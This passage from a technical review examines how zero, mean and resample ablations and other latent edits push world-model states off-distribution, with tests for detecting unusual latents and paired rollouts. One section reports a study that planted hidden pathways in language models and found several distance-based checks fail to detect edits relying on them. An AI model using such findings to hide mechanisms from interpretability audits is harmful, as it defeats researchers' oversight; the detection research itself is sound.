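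Grant and colleagues mainly used the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. As a baseline, they also measured the distance between natural activations and the natural counterparts that each edit was meant to imitate, because two samples of natural activations never match exactly. All three edits produced larger distances than this baseline, even the autoencoder, which is only meant to reproduce its input. Grant and colleagues don't conclude that the methods or the resulting findings are wrong, because that depends on how the difference affects the rest of the network.

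### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Many claims still hold if the divergence doesn't affect the later layers. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W* and the edit adds a vector *v* with *Wv* = 0, the layer's output doesn't change. Such directions are common in a large latent. If an actor has 10,000 inputs and 1,000 units in its first layer, at least 9,000 independent directions have no effect on it. The recurrent update has different weights, so some of these directions may still affect it.

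A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural states but affects behaviour after the edit. Grant and colleagues built a small example. The network receives four numbers and computes three units:

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
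\end{aligned}
$$

It outputs A if the units sum to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The mean-difference patch from B to A adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Input | *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
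| First B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Second B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Mean of the A states | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | B |

The patch flips both answers, but in the first case it works entirely through *u*₃, which is zero on all four natural states. The experiment therefore appears to confirm a mechanism for recognising A that the network never uses.

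The last row isn't in the paper but follows from the same weights. It matters for mean ablation because the average of the two A states gets the answer B. It also weakens one of the paper's checks. Grant and colleagues project the patched states onto the region between the natural A states, find that the flip disappears, and take this as confirmation that divergence caused the flip. But both patched states project onto exactly that average, so the flip also disappears for the second one, which used an ordinary unit.

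Some effects of a hidden pathway appear only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the network, which has a third possible answer C and an extra context input, the first patched state gives A when the context input is below 0.75. At 0.9 it gives C, which no natural state would give at that level. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Testing every context is infeasible, so they recommend reporting any divergence that affects the later layers and repeating the edit in several contexts.

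Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. An edit that leaves the action unchanged doesn't undermine a claim about the action, but it may invalidate a claim about how an intermediate layer computed that action. Similarly, hidden pathways matter less if the goal is only to show that an edit can control the agent.

### Training edits to diverge less

Grant and colleagues reduced divergence by changing how distributed alignment search learns its coordinates. For each swap, they average natural activations that already have the combination of variable values the swap should produce. Calling that average *h*₍CL₎ and the edited activation *ĥ*, they add a loss

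$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac12 \lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac12 \cos(\hat h,\, h_{\text{CL}})
$$

which pulls the edited activation towards the average in both position and direction. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this loss reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the share of swaps that gave the predicted answer.

They tested a version of the loss that applies only to the coordinates that matter for behaviour, using artificial data with ten classes. When trained on behaviour alone, the search had an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the two relevant features, and 99.7% of its swaps gave the predicted answer. When trained on the new loss alone, it had a distance of 0.007, and 99.88% of its swaps gave the predicted answer. Alignments with less divergence were also more accurate on classes left out of training. Across 30 training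 runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes. However, the runs used three different losses, so part of the relationship may reflect other differences between the losses.

The method reduces all divergence, whether or not it is harmful. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway, and they leave open how to identify harmful divergence. The loss also applies only to edits with trainable parameters, which zero, mean and resample ablation lack. Its target is an average, which can be a bad state to aim for. In the small network above, the target for class A would be the state for which the network outputs B, and in a one-hot code the target would usually be a blend that is not a valid code.

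### Setting the cut-off from natural states

For an ordinary ablation, the practical alternative is to measure how unusual each edited latent is and give less weight to results from the most unusual ones. At least four tests can measure this, and they miss different kinds of unusual latents.

| Test | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Valid form of each part | Zeros and blends in *z* | Valid parts that don't fit together; nearly any problem in *h* |
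| Distance to natural states | Hybrids, if it measures *h* and *z* together | Blends of natural states |
| Probability of *z* given *h* | Codes that contradict memory | Contradictions within *z*; a strange *h* |
| Decoding and encoding again | Codes with no matching picture | Anything the decoder doesn't draw |

A raw score from any of these measures means little, and a fixed cut-off can mislead. The *reward-lens* library flags any patched activation with a Mahalanobis distance above 2. This distance measures how far a point lies from the mean relative to the natural spread in that direction. With ten normally distributed dimensions, about 95% of natural activations would be flagged too. The library then labels a flagged edit "pernicious" if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference, and "harmless" otherwise. If nearly everything is flagged, the label depends only on the size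 of the edit's effect.

A better cut-off comes from running the test on natural states the experimenter has set aside. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, did this for a robot's world model with conformal prediction, a method that turns a set of ordinary scores into a cut-off with a known false-alarm rate. It needs no examples of abnormal states. With *n* scores and a tolerated false-alarm rate α, the cut-off is the score at rank

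$$
\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil
$$

counting from the smallest. With 99 scores and a 5% rate, that is the 95th, and a new natural score exceeds it at most 5% of the time.

The guarantee assumes that the scores are interchangeable, but scores from successive steps of an episode are not. Seo and colleagues therefore give each trajectory a single score, a high quantile of the values at its individual steps. For checking single edited states, scoring one randomly chosen state from each held-out episode is a better match. Running all four tests at 5% could reject up to 20% of natural states, so each test needs a stricter rate, such as 1.25%.

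The held-out states have to come from a reference set that suits the network under test, and they should be as varied as the recipient states. A cut-off calculated from easy episodes will make the latents from every difficult moment look damaged.

### Valid form and distance to natural states

The form test checks whether a latent follows the rules for its type, with a small tolerance for rounding. All natural states should pass. If any fail, the check has a bug or the edit is at the wrong point in the code. For a one-hot *z*, the test rejects zeros and most means, but it passes every resampled code, regardless of the *h* it is paired with.

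The distance test compares the edited latent with its nearest neighbours among recorded states. It must treat *h* and *z* together, because a hybrid of one recorded state's *h* and another's *z* has a distance of zero on each part separately. Adding the two distances requires putting them on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its typical value between natural neighbours. Otherwise, the part with more or larger numbers dominates the sum.

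A more direct way to find hybrids is to take the 20 recorded states with the most similar *h*, excluding the recipient's own episode, and count how many variables of the edited code agree with theirs. The same count for held-out natural states gives the cut-off. If natural codes typically agree with their neighbours on 25 of 32 variables and the edited code agrees on 6, the edited code is a poor match for *h*.

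Averages tend to pass distance tests because they lie in the middle of the data. If the 32 variables of *z* are independent and use their options equally often, a real code is √31, or about 5.6, from the mean code. The nearest of 50,000 other real codes usually matches it on about seven variables and is about 7.1 away. The mean code therefore looks more typical than a real one by nearest-neighbour distance. Real codes are more clustered than this calculation assumes, but the form test should still come first.

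Some of Grant and colleagues' other measures have the same weakness. Their local PCA distance is how far a point lies from a flat surface fitted through its natural neighbours. This sensibly allows for gaps between recorded states, but any blend of those neighbours also lies on the surface, so its distance is zero.

### How Mahalanobis distance misleads

Mahalanobis distance detects broken correlations well. For a state *x*, with natural mean μ and covariance Σ, it is

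$$
D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}
$$

Take two units with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95. In a recipient at (1.5, 1.5), the units agree, and *D* is about 1.5. Replacing the second value with −1.5 from a donor gives (1.5, −1.5). Each value is only 1.5 standard deviations from its mean, but now

$$
D^2 = \frac{1.5^2 + 1.5^2 + 2(0.95)(1.5)(1.5)}{1 - 0.95^2} = 90, \qquad D \approx 9.5
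$$

If the units are normally distributed, only 5% of natural states exceed 2.4. A check on each unit separately would have passed the swap.

Setting only the second unit to its mean gives (1.5, 0), with a distance of 4.8. Setting both to their means gives (0, 0), with a distance of 0. The mean of the whole latent always has a distance of 0, because *D* measures distance from the mean. This holds even if the latent never takes that value. For example, if the agent spends as long looking for the key as carrying it, the earlier unit that switches from −0.8 to 0.8 has a mean of 0, which it never takes. Every full mean ablation therefore passes a Mahalanobis distance test, so passing isn't evidence that mean ablation is on-distribution.

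Rejecting unusually small distances helps when the latent is large. With 500 normally distributed units, nearly all natural states have a *D* between 20 and 25, so a *D* of 0 is much more unusual than a *D* of 26. This doesn't help when the latent has only one or two units, because small distances are then common.

Σ is also hard to estimate. DreamerV3's largest recurrent states have thousands of units, and the estimated Σ has no inverse unless there are more independent states than units. A common shortcut is to keep only the directions with the most variance. In the two-unit example, the direction in which the units agree holds 97.5% of the variance. A rule that keeps 95% of the variance would discard the other direction, and the swapped point would then land exactly on the mean. The discarded directions need a separate score because mismatched parts appear there.

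### The probability of the code given memory

Dreamer's dynamics predictor offers a test built for this latent. It assigns a probability to every option of every variable given *h*, so the surprise of an edited code *z′* is

$$
S(z' \mid h) = -\sum_i \log p_i(z'_i \mid h)
$$

If *h* makes a wall nearly certain, a door code has high surprise. In DreamerV3, the uniform mixture limits the surprise from one 64-option variable to about 8.8 nats. The formula applies only to one-hot codes, so a blend of codes has no score.

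Natural surprise varies widely, since turning a corner can reveal something that couldn't be predicted from *h*. The surprise of a door code swapped in at such a moment may fall well within the natural range, which is reasonable because the agent could have found a door there.

The test has two other gaps. First, because the predictor treats the variables as independent given *h*, a door without a handle can be no more surprising than a door with one. Second, after an edit to *h*, the test checks only whether the new *h* predicts the code, so a meaningless *h* that gives every option a moderate probability can pass. A draw from the prior will also usually pass, because the test scores it under the distribution it came from, so that baseline needs a different test.

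Researchers have already used these quantities to detect unfamiliar situations. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, trained DreamerV2 agents and then changed the environment, for example by making the cars invisible in the Atari game Freeway. They flag a step as novel when this inequality fails:

$$
\mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h)\bigr] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h_0)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(z|h,x)\,\|\,q(z|h_0,x)\bigr]
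$$

The left side measures how far the image moved the code from the prediction. The right side measures how much the image improves a prediction made with an empty memory *h*₀. The bound needs no tuned cut-off, but it depends on an ablation of *h*, since *h*₀ replaces the agent's memory.

In unchanged environments, the bound's false alarm rate was 1% or less. The left side alone ranked changed steps above ordinary ones with an AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) of at least 0.99 for the invisible cars and several other changes, but only 0.51 for altered damping in a simulated four-legged robot. A low value on the left side therefore doesn't prove that the agent's situation is familiar.

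The opposite error occurred in a small grid world. An agent trained to walk from left to right had almost no experience of the far side of a door, so the method flagged that view as novel, although the door had not changed. Training the agent from both sides raised the method's accuracy at identifying the real change from 0.49 to 0.91. A donor from a rarely visited room may fail the check for the same reason, even if its latent is genuine.

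These experiments changed the environment without editing the latent, so their error rates may not carry over to latent edits. They do suggest that the divergence between the latent code and the model's prediction of it is a useful score, and that experimenters should record which kinds of natural states the score flags as off-distribution.

### Decoding the state and encoding it again

The last test decodes the edited latent into a picture, passes the picture back through the encoder with the same *h*, and compares the resulting code with the edited one:

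$$
(h, z') \;\xrightarrow{\text{decoder}}\; \hat x \;\xrightarrow{\text{encoder, with } h}\; q(z \mid h, \hat x)
$$

The encoder should give *z′* a high probability if *z′* describes a view that the model can represent. But if *z′* mixes half a door with half a corridor, the decoded picture may be a blur, which the encoder turns into a different code.

*Mind Dreamer* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds this loop into training. Its agent, based on DreamerV3, learns partly from imagined rollouts that start in latent states produced by a generator. A penalty on the mismatch between each state and its re-encoded version keeps the generator from producing states the model can't represent, and a second penalty discourages states whose next step the model predicts with high uncertainty. The agent learned 1.67 times faster than DreamerV3 on average, but this doesn't measure how accurately the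 loop separates good latents from bad ones.

Decoding and re-encoding also changes natural codes, because the decoder loses detail and the encoder's output is uncertain. If natural codes keep 29 of 32 variables on average, an edited code that keeps 28 is unremarkable.

Comparing latent codes is better than comparing decoded pictures. Zollicoffer and colleagues found that the divergence between the prior and posterior codes usually detected changes better than a comparison of the pictures decoded from them. When they altered the floors in the Atari game Kangaroo, the code divergence scored 0.79 and the picture comparison 0.28. In a picture comparison, slight errors over a large area can outweigh a small missing object. Reconstruction error can still reveal unfamiliar inputs. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) uses DreamerV3's error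 as a measure of distance from the training data, and *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) trains a separate autoencoder to score predicted latents.

The loop can't check information that the decoder leaves out. For example, if *h* stores information about a key that never appears on screen, damaging that information doesn't change the decoded image. The encoder also receives *h*, so it may fill in what the image lacks and make a poor code look consistent.

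All four tests should be run at the point of the edit. Seo and colleagues warn that world models often turn unfamiliar inputs into normal-looking predictions, so testing only the next latent gives overconfident results. They train several networks to predict the next latent and measure how much the predictions disagree. An experimenter could run the same check on the edited latent and the chosen action to measure how well the model has learned that transition.

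### What a pass does and does not establish

An edit that looks typical can still work through the wrong mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed exactly which edits depended on them.

Among edits that produced the predicted answer, nearest-neighbour and local PCA distances poorly identified those that relied on a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", their AUC was between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model. An AUC below 0.5 means that edits relying on the planted pathway tended to be closer to the natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often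 needs a larger change. Mahalanobis distance did better in some settings and worse in others.

An algorithm from Grant and colleagues takes the part of an edit that falls outside the surface of natural states, adds it to other natural states, and checks whether the output changes. Its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

Liu and Chen had more success with later layers. They forced each later neuron into the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. When only the combination of neuron values was unnatural, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Projecting the activity onto nearby natural activity before the test raised most of those scores, but one stayed at chance. For a Dreamer actor, the equivalent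 test would record each hidden unit's range over natural states that led to the same action, force the units into those ranges after the edit, and check whether the agent still chooses that action.

In the models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. This is reassuring about ordinary patching, but the same check detected at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that worked through unnatural combinations. Edits found by optimisation deserve more suspicion. On the pronoun task, when planted pathways could push neurons outside their ranges, distributed alignment search routed 81 to 100% of its successes through those pathways. Li and Janson's optimal constant is also found by optimisation, but the goal is to minimise damage rather than produce a particular answer.

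Even when the mechanism is natural, the edited state can represent something the experimenter didn't intend. For example, they might remove a wall by writing in the code for a door. The edited state can pass all four tests if the remembered corridor could have led to a door. The state is typical, but it represents a door that isn't there, so the result doesn't show how the agent acts without information about the wall.

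None of the four tests can detect this, because they compare the edited state with natural states in general. If the edit was meant to change a specific fact, the right comparison is a replay with that fact changed. The edited latent should be closer to the latent from that replay than to latents from replays with other facts changed. An ablation meant only to remove information has no such replay to compare against, because the simulator can't produce a view that leaves what is ahead unspecified.

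A pass does make it less likely that the agent acted strangely because its latent was unlike anything in training, though a failure doesn't establish that cause. For example, the swap with a distance of 9.5 has no effect on the action if the actor ignores the second unit in the correlated pair. Repeating the distance test on the output of the actor's first layer removes the directions that this layer ignores, so the result better reflects how the edit affected the decision.

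## Following the edit through later steps

The checks so far concern the latent at the moment of the edit. In a recurrent world model, that latent is also an input to the next latent, so the edit keeps affecting later steps after the experimenter stops editing. Its effect can fade, persist or grow. The model can also turn the edited latent into an ordinary one that represents some other situation.

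Let δ₀ be the difference between the edited and untouched latents just after the edit, and δₖ the difference *k* steps later. For a small edit, Yao and colleagues approximate the later difference by multiplying the original one by a chain of matrices:

$$
\delta_k \approx J_{k-1} \cdots J_1 J_0\, \delta_0
$$

Each *J* holds the derivatives of the model's transition at one step of the untouched run, so it describes how the next latent responds to a small change in the current one. The edit fades if the matrices shrink the difference at every step, and grows if they stretch it. If they rotate the difference, an edit that improved the prediction at first may make later predictions worse.

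In Dreamer's gated recurrent unit, a hidden unit whose gate *u* stays at 0.2 keeps 80% of its old value at each step, so about 17% of an edit survives eight steps through this carry-over. A hidden unit whose gate stays near 0 keeps almost all of the edit. The approximation assumes a small edit and a smooth transition, but zeroing all of *h* is a large edit, and a sampled code changes in jumps. Experimenters therefore have to run the model to measure the edit's effect on later steps.

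### When an edit turns into a different natural state

Suppose someone zeroes *h* while the agent stands in a corridor, and within a few steps the model settles on a latent that normally represents the starting room. The decoded picture is sharp and the latent looks typical, but the agent isn't in the starting room.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found signs of this behaviour in recurrent state-space models trained on four simulated control tasks. They started imagined rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar latents, which they told apart by how much five separately trained predictors disagreed about the next latent. Rollouts from unfamiliar latents drifted towards common paths through the latent space. The predictors disagreed less along the way, but the predicted body positions remained far from those the simulator produced under the same actions. A model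 that predicted body positions directly, without a learned latent, became unstable instead.

Berger and colleagues treat their pictures of this drift as observations rather than definitive findings. Their unfamiliar latents also arose during ordinary rollouts, not from edits. If edited latents drift in the same way, that is another reason to run typicality tests at the moment of the edit. Two distances are worth tracking afterwards:

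| Distance from the untouched run | Distance from natural latents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks to almost nothing | Within the natural range | The edit has faded |
| Stays large or grows | Shrinks to the natural range | The model has settled into a different natural state |
| Stays large or grows | Stays large | The latent is still off-distribution |

A copy of a donor's whole latent starts within the natural range, so for that edit only the first distance is informative.

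### Editing once or holding the edit

A one-time edit overwrites the component at a single step and then lets the model run. A held edit overwrites it again at every step.

After a one-time edit, the model may recover the missing information from another part of *h* or from the next image, so unchanged behavior doesn't show that the agent never used it. Holding the edit over several steps stops that component from recovering the information, which shows whether the agent can do without the component for that long. But the rest of the latent keeps changing around the held value, so every step creates a new hybrid state.

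The baselines also behave differently when held:

- **Zeros or a single mean** freeze the component. If a unit counts the steps since the last turn, holding it stops the count, which never happens in a natural run. A separate mean for each time step lets the count advance.
- **A resampled value** can stay frozen, come from a new donor at each step, or follow one donor's run from step to step. With a new donor each time, a door may appear and vanish on alternate steps. Following one donor keeps the component's natural timing.
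- **The reset state**, written into *h* and *z* before every recurrent update, produces an agent that treats each step as the beginning of an episode. This is a coherent way to test what the agent can do without memory.

A one-time edit is better for studying whether the model itself carries a change forward. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* rules out repeated corrections for this reason. If the experimenter rewrites a disc's velocity at every step, the disc will follow the requested path even in a model that would otherwise discard the change immediately.

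### Sharing actions and random noise

Two runs of a Dreamer agent soon diverge even without an edit, because the model samples its codes and the actor samples its actions. Both runs need to use the same random numbers to isolate the edit's effect.

Ma, Shi and Xu (2026), in *Twin Rollouts*, give a formal definition of such paired runs for video world models. The two branches share everything up to the branching point and reuse the same stored noise afterwards. The branches may differ in their actions or in an edited state. For an ablation, the procedure is as follows:

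1. Run the model up to the chosen step and save the complete latent.
2. Make two copies and edit one of them.
3. Run both copies forward with the same actions and the same random numbers at each time step.
4. Compare them at the edit and at several later steps, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.
5. Repeat the procedure without an edit. The copies should match exactly, and any difference is a bug.
6. Repeat the edit with other sets of random numbers and in other episodes.

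Suppose one variable of *z* has two equally likely options, and the edit raises the first option's probability from 0.5 to 0.6. If the runs use separate random numbers, they sample different options half the time, just as two unedited runs would. If they share a random number between 0 and 1, the unedited run samples the first option when the number is below 0.5, and the edited run does so when it is below 0.6. The runs then differ in 10% of draws, and the edit causes every difference.

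Ma and colleagues index the noise by time step, so both runs use the same random numbers at each step. Otherwise, one extra draw in the edited run would shift all its later random numbers. Resample ablation can easily cause this shift if the code that picks the donor uses the model's own random-number generator. Using a separate generator for donors avoids the problem.

The sampling method also matters when a variable has more than two options. Suppose an edit changes the probabilities of options A, B and C from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Only 0.2 of the probability has moved, from C to A. But if the sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments for A, B and C in that order, the choice changes in 40% of draws, because lengthening A's segment shifts B's. Gumbel sampling, which Yao and colleagues use for DreamerV3, adds a separate random number to each option's logit and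 picks the largest total, so the order of the options has no effect. Both methods give the same averages over many draws, but an edit's effect on a particular run can depend on which one is used.

Ma and colleagues show the benefit of shared noise in one small grid world. When the branches shared noise, almost nothing changed outside the region that the intervention should affect, and the few changes that did appear there were model errors. Without shared noise, sampling differences filled the area outside that region and hid those errors.

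Whether the edited and unedited runs should share the same actions must be decided separately. Berger and colleagues distinguish open-loop rollouts, which follow a fixed list of actions, from closed-loop rollouts, in which the policy picks each action from the current latent. With fixed actions, any later difference between the runs comes from the latent. If each run picks its own actions, one changed turn can send the agents down different corridors, and the measured difference includes everything that follows. Closed-loop runs are needed to study behaviour, but fixed actions show more clearly how long the edit's direct effect lasts.

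### What new observations correct

A latent edit doesn't change the environment, so the edited and unedited agents receive identical images if the actions are fixed and the environment randomness is the same. Any difference between the agents is then internal.

The encoder, or the dynamics predictor in imagination, replaces an edited code *z* after one step. The edit can then influence later codes only through *h*.

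Observations correct *h* more slowly, because they reach it only through later codes. How much they correct depends on what the agent can see. If an experimenter edits *z* to encode a door while the agent faces a wall, the next image will show the wall, and the trace of the door in *h* may soon disappear. If the experimenter instead removes the memory of a door the agent passed two turns ago, no image will restore it until the agent goes back. The experimenter can distinguish these cases by running the edit both with and without new observations. If an effect lasts in imagination but disappears when the agent receives images, observations can correct it.

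A trained readout can miss the edited fact even if *h* still holds it. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tried to read current task variables from six parts or versions of DreamerV3's latent at four checkpoints. Only the encoder's centred logits met the accuracy requirements at all four. The sampled *z*, the most likely *z*, *h*, and *h* combined with the sampled *z* never met them. A readout's failure on an edited *h* is therefore meaningful only if the same readout works on unedited states.

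### A reference patch in three world models

Yao and colleagues developed RolloutFaith, a framework to measure how long the benefit of a one-time edit lasts. They tested DreamerV3, the transformer-based STORM, and DIAMOND, which uses diffusion to generate each frame from the previous four. The tasks were Crafter, CoinRun and Cartpole, which involves balancing a pole.

Each model made four predictions without observations, received one edit during the fifth, and then predicted eight more frames by itself, with the same actions and noise as an unedited run. The test set had 229 edit points from 133 episodes or game levels.

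The main edit was the reference patch described earlier, which swaps in values computed from the real observation. In DreamerV3 it changes *z* but not *h*. The table shows how many points the patch added to the predicted picture's accuracy, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model and task | At the edit | 1 step later | Average over 8 later steps | At the 8th step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
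| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.23 | 12.81 | 10.76 | 8.02 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 5.97 | 6.00 | 9.01 | 12.71 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.62 | 7.13 | 4.14 | 1.47 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.71 | 2.11 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| STORM, Crafter | 8.32 | 5.21 | 3.62 | 1.97 |
| STORM, Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.52 | 8.90 | 8.09 |
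| STORM, CoinRun | 6.17 | 4.58 | 3.35 | 2.65 |

The patch improved the later predictions in all nine combinations. For all three models on Crafter, and for DIAMOND and STORM on CoinRun, the average gain fell as the measured period grew from one step to eight. DIAMOND's gain on Cartpole more than doubled between the edit and the eighth step. The effect of the same kind of edit can therefore fade in one task and grow in another, even in the same model.

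A single STORM run on CoinRun shows why the edited run needs to be compared with the untouched one. The patch raised terrain accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had dropped to 70.0%, lower than before the patch, but the untouched run had fallen to 61.3%, so the edited run was still 8.7 points ahead.

Yao and colleagues also tried a reference from the wrong time. For DreamerV3 on Crafter, a patch computed from current images gave an immediate gain of 2.71 points, while one computed from images eight steps earlier gave an immediate loss of 0.48. The earlier reference still gave an average gain of 0.42 over the next eight steps, compared with 1.24 for the current one, so an immediate loss doesn't rule out a later gain. Edit size doesn't explain the difference, because the two edits averaged almost the same size, at 73.47 and 73.64.

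The reference patch requires the real observation, so Yao and colleagues compared it with ten editors that estimate the correction from training examples. The patch had a larger average later gain than the best editor in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. Many editors had learned corrections that didn't transfer. Of the 90 combinations of editor, model and task, 68 did worse on test data than on validation data, including 25 that went from helping to harming.

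The exception was DreamerV3 on Cartpole, where the editor LoReFT gained 3.22 points over the later steps, compared with 0.92 for the patch. LoReFT learns a correction in only a few directions and was fitted to reduce the error in the edited picture. It may have compensated for DreamerV3's prediction errors as well as supplying missing information, though the experiment doesn't establish why it gained more.

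In four of the nine combinations, the best editor at one step was no longer the best over eight steps. Splitting the data by the type of actions that followed the edit changed the best editor in five combinations. An experimenter who measures only one horizon under one action sequence could therefore pick the wrong editor, even after recording perfectly what happened at the edit.

### Restoring one part of the latent

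To find out which of *z* and *h* carries an edit forward, Yao and colleagues let the edit act for one step, restored one of the two to its value in the untouched run, and measured the picture over steps 9 to 24. Restoring both reproduced the later steps of the untouched run exactly, which confirmed that no other hidden variable carried the edit.

The clearest result came from DreamerV3 on Cartpole with a delayed version of LoReFT, trained to improve the four frames after the edit instead of the edited frame. Its later gain was 4.95 points. Restoring *h* removed 4.68 of them, while restoring *z* removed 0.18. The reference patch had a smaller gain of 1.22 points but showed the same pattern, with restoring *h* removing 1.10 and restoring *z* removing 0.14.

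The edit enters this model through *z*, but its later effect depends mostly on *h*. By the time the current *z* was restored, the recurrent update had already used the edited code to compute a new *h*. In STORM, on the same task, the effect depended on both the current code and the transformer's stored history. Restoring the code removed 3.10 points of a 5.54-point gain, and restoring the history removed 2.80.

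Those two losses add up to 5.90 points, more than the whole gain, so they are not separate shares of it. Part of each loss may also come from the hybrid state that Yao and colleagues warn about. With DIAMOND on Cartpole, for example, restoring the newest frame reduced a gain of 12.88 points by 14.09, leaving the prediction 1.20 points worse than in the untouched run. The restored frame followed an edited one, and the mismatch may have misrepresented the pole's motion.

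Random edits help to estimate how much of a loss comes from this kind of mixing. For three combinations of model and task, Yao and colleagues applied a random edit of the same size, restored the same component, and subtracted the resulting loss from the loss after the real edit. This gave twelve comparisons, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in five:

| Model and task | Edit | Restored part | Loss beyond the random control |
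|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | Reference patch | *h* | 0.96 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | Delayed LoReFT | *h* | 4.62 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | Delayed LoReFT | *z* | 0.22 |
| STORM, Cartpole | Reference patch | *z* | 3.55 |
| STORM, Cartpole | Reference patch | Stored history | 2.84 |

All five came from Cartpole. The four comparisons for STORM on Crafter were inconclusive. The role of *h* in DreamerV3 is therefore well supported on Cartpole. Restoring *h* also removed most of the patch's later gain in Crafter and CoinRun, but no random controls are available for DreamerV3 on those tasks.

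The subtraction is only a partial remedy, because a random edit may mix with the restored component differently from the real edit. For an ablation, it would be worth adding a version that takes the untouched component from a different natural run. If that version causes a similar loss, the original restoration probably shows little about what the component carried.

### An edit that leaves its original coordinates

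Two studies of a small recurrent model suggest that, after an edit to a few units, watching those units can fail to show whether the edit has lasted even a single step.

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* edits a colliding disc's velocity once, by changing the 192-number recurrent state along a few fixed directions. Four directions were enough to meet the study's criteria, but one or two were not. The procedure passed fully on two of three newly trained models, which met the replication standard.

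The study compares each edit with a run in which the model receives an observation of the disc with its changed velocity through the normal update. The model could predict the new path in that run, so the edit had a natural target to match. If it couldn't, the failure of a latent edit would reveal little. Comparison with an untouched run was equally necessary because, in the tests of position edits, which failed their controls, the untouched run and a random edit also met the basic accuracy criterion.

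The velocity edit used only four directions, but its effect spread to the rest of the recurrent state. In a linear fit to the model's one-step changes, 97 to 98% of the four directions' influence was on the rest of the state.

A follow-up paper, *Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026), tracked the difference between edited and untouched states directly. One step after the edit, the original four directions held only 0.8 to 13.7% of the difference's squared length, depending on the trained model. A random difference would have about 2.1% there (4 of 192 dimensions). Most of the difference was still concentrated in four directions of the recurrent state, but those directions changed at each step. Chen and Liu computed them by moving the original four forward with the chain of matrices from the start of this section. The new directions held 86.9 to 97.4% of the squared length after one step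 and 87.8 to 98.3% after twelve.

They then restarted the model from the untouched state plus the difference that the matrices predicted. On a scale where 0 is the untouched run and 1 matches the edited run's improvement, the median result ranged from 0.74 to 1.03 across 18 groups of tests. The pattern also appeared in an LSTM, another type of recurrent network, but its six-dimensional starting edit was easier to get right because it came from the true difference between the two situations.

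The matrices are less reliable for predicting the entire outcome of a full-sized edit. When Chen and Liu used derivatives at the unedited state to predict the change in the next eight steps of output, the median error was between 19% and 116% of the actual change. The errors were larger when the edit altered a collision. For edits a tenth of the full size, derivatives ranked the effects of 52 directions almost perfectly. Derivatives can therefore help choose which parts of *h* to ablate, but they can't replace the ablation.

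The same movement can mislead someone studying Dreamer. If an experimenter zeroes 20 units of *h* and finds them back at normal values a step later, the edit may still be present in the thousands of other units. The distance between the two runs should therefore be computed over the whole latent.

### What carries over to zeros, means and random donors

None of these three studies compares zero, mean and random-resample ablation. Their edits insert information rather than remove it. The editor that Yao and colleagues call "mean" adds the average training correction to the current value, whereas mean ablation would replace the value with an average.

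The results still support some inferences about the baselines. The ranking of editors changed with the horizon, so the baseline that does the least damage at the edit might do more damage than another baseline eight steps later. The stale-reference result shows that two edits of equal size can have opposite immediate effects, so scaling a mean edit and a resampled edit to the same length wouldn't make them equivalent. That result also supports matching donors on time.

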